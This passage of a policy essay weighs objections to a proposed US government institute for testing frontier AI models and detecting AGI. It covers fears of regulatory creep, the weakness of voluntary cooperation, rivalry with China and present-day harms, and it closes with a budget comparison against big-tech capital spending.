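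A subtler objection is that a body created only to measure would gradually lead to heavy regulation. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues more broadly against state ownership and central control, which he thinks would replace competition between firms with political decisions. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), say it envisions "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". Someone would have to decide which systems such a ban covered, and an institute with tests and staff would be an obvious choice.

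The fear is reasonable, and Castro can't dismiss it entirely, since he wanted the institute to announce an AGI that "requires a new level of risk management". But a lack of information does not prevent the government from intervening. Stix (2021) observes in *Foundations for the Future* that governments surprised by events tend to use existing institutions and laws, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Export controls in June 2026 fit this description well. Whittlestone and Clark thought that good monitoring would let officials intervene earlier and more lightly. The opposite could happen after a positive finding, because it would increase the demand for rules. A credible negative finding would reduce that demand.

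Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so the wording of the first law would matter more than promises about how officials will use it. A sceptical Congress could write a mandate that covers testing and reporting but leaves every restriction on developers to separate legislation.

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that government testing need not slow the industry down. They claim that American dominance in AI will depend on breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing models as well as on building faster ones. Their argument is plausible for reliability testing, because customers such as hospitals and banks need evidence that a product is reliable. It is less convincing for a finding of AGI, which might lead some customers to buy at once and others to wait.

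### Is voluntary cooperation too weak?

Other critics think the powers in Castro's plan are too weak. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary disclosures depend on "their goodwill," which is not sufficient. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls voluntary review "not a durable solution" and proposes banning the release of any model that fails a compulsory safety test. Transformer adds that neither the federal government nor the frontier companies have to listen to the existing testers.

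The James Madison Institute argues that developers already cooperate, and could share models with important new abilities a few weeks before release without any new law. That would help with products, but not with a model that a company uses only for its own research. Londoño doubts that the present system is voluntary, because he thinks companies that refuse to take part will probably face retaliation. If he is right, the system has the uncertainty of a voluntary scheme and some of the drawbacks of a compulsory one.

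Congress could partly satisfy both sides by giving an institute a legal right to examine frontier models, including internal ones, but not the power to block them, which free-market critics fear most. This would go well beyond the customer-level access that Whittlestone and Clark recommended, and companies would worry about leaks. Without a right like this, extra money would only improve the testing of models that developers had already chosen to show.

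### Rivalry with China and present harms

A detection institute could contribute to the "suicide race" that Tegmark warned about when discussing state projects to build AGI. If it announced that an American company had succeeded, China might spend more to catch up. Whittlestone and Clark recommend monitoring as a way for a country to see where it is falling behind and to gain "a strategic edge". Legislators could use the findings to demand faster development.

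Castro replies that shared research on how to identify AGI would give both countries a common understanding. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw an opportunity for safety talks with Beijing, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Curi reports that some people consider Musk's idea unlikely because competition is so fierce. Secrecy is also dangerous because a government that does not know how far its rival has got may assume the worst. An accurate report that a rival was six months behind would probably calm people who believed it was ahead and alarm those who believed it was years behind.

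Some researchers object that speculation about future machines takes attention and money from people whom AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, and several colleagues made this argument in their 2023 response to the call for a six-month pause. Whittlestone and Clark's plan partly answers the objection, because its pilots include work on bias and a record of actual harm, and the same staff and datasets could be used to study both present harms and future machines. Castro's narrower institute would not help people whom AI already harms, such as those denied a loan by a faulty system.

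Even a small budget for the institute could take money from other programmes. The Federation of American Scientists wants new appropriations for its enlarged centre but suggests that the first money might come from "reprogramming", which means moving funds from other government work. Congress could avoid this by appropriating the full amount separately.

### The cost

The Federation of American Scientists gives the most detailed budget for a comparable body, which it calls "CAISI+". This body would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing centre where evaluators could run developers' models without exposing them to foreign spies. The federation suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models in 2024.

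For comparison, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026. The midpoint, $730 billion, is about $83 million an hour.

| Item | Cost | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal testing centre, mid-2025 | $10 million a year | 7 minutes |
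| CAISI+, annual budget | $67–155 million | 48 minutes to 1 hour 52 minutes |
| CAISI+, setting up | $155–275 million | 1 hour 52 minutes to 3 hours 18 minutes |
| UK AISI, initial funding | About $125 million | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Oak Ridge supercomputing facility, operations | About $200–300 million a year | 2 hours 24 minutes to 3 hours 36 minutes |

The companies' figures include data centres for ordinary cloud services and exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are only a rough guide to what developers spend on frontier AI. They do show that a serious institute would cost little compared with what the industry it monitored spends. Even the highest annual budget would come to less than 50 cents per American.

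Even at a low cost, the institute is worth funding only if it prevents enough harm. If it costs $155 million a year and its warning could prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it breaks even when it has about a 1 in 6,500 chance each year of preventing that loss. That chance looks easy to exceed, but the calculation assumes that somebody acts on the warning. Officials seem to have largely ignored the federal tests of Fable, and if they ignored the institute's findings too, even perfect detection would not prevent the loss.
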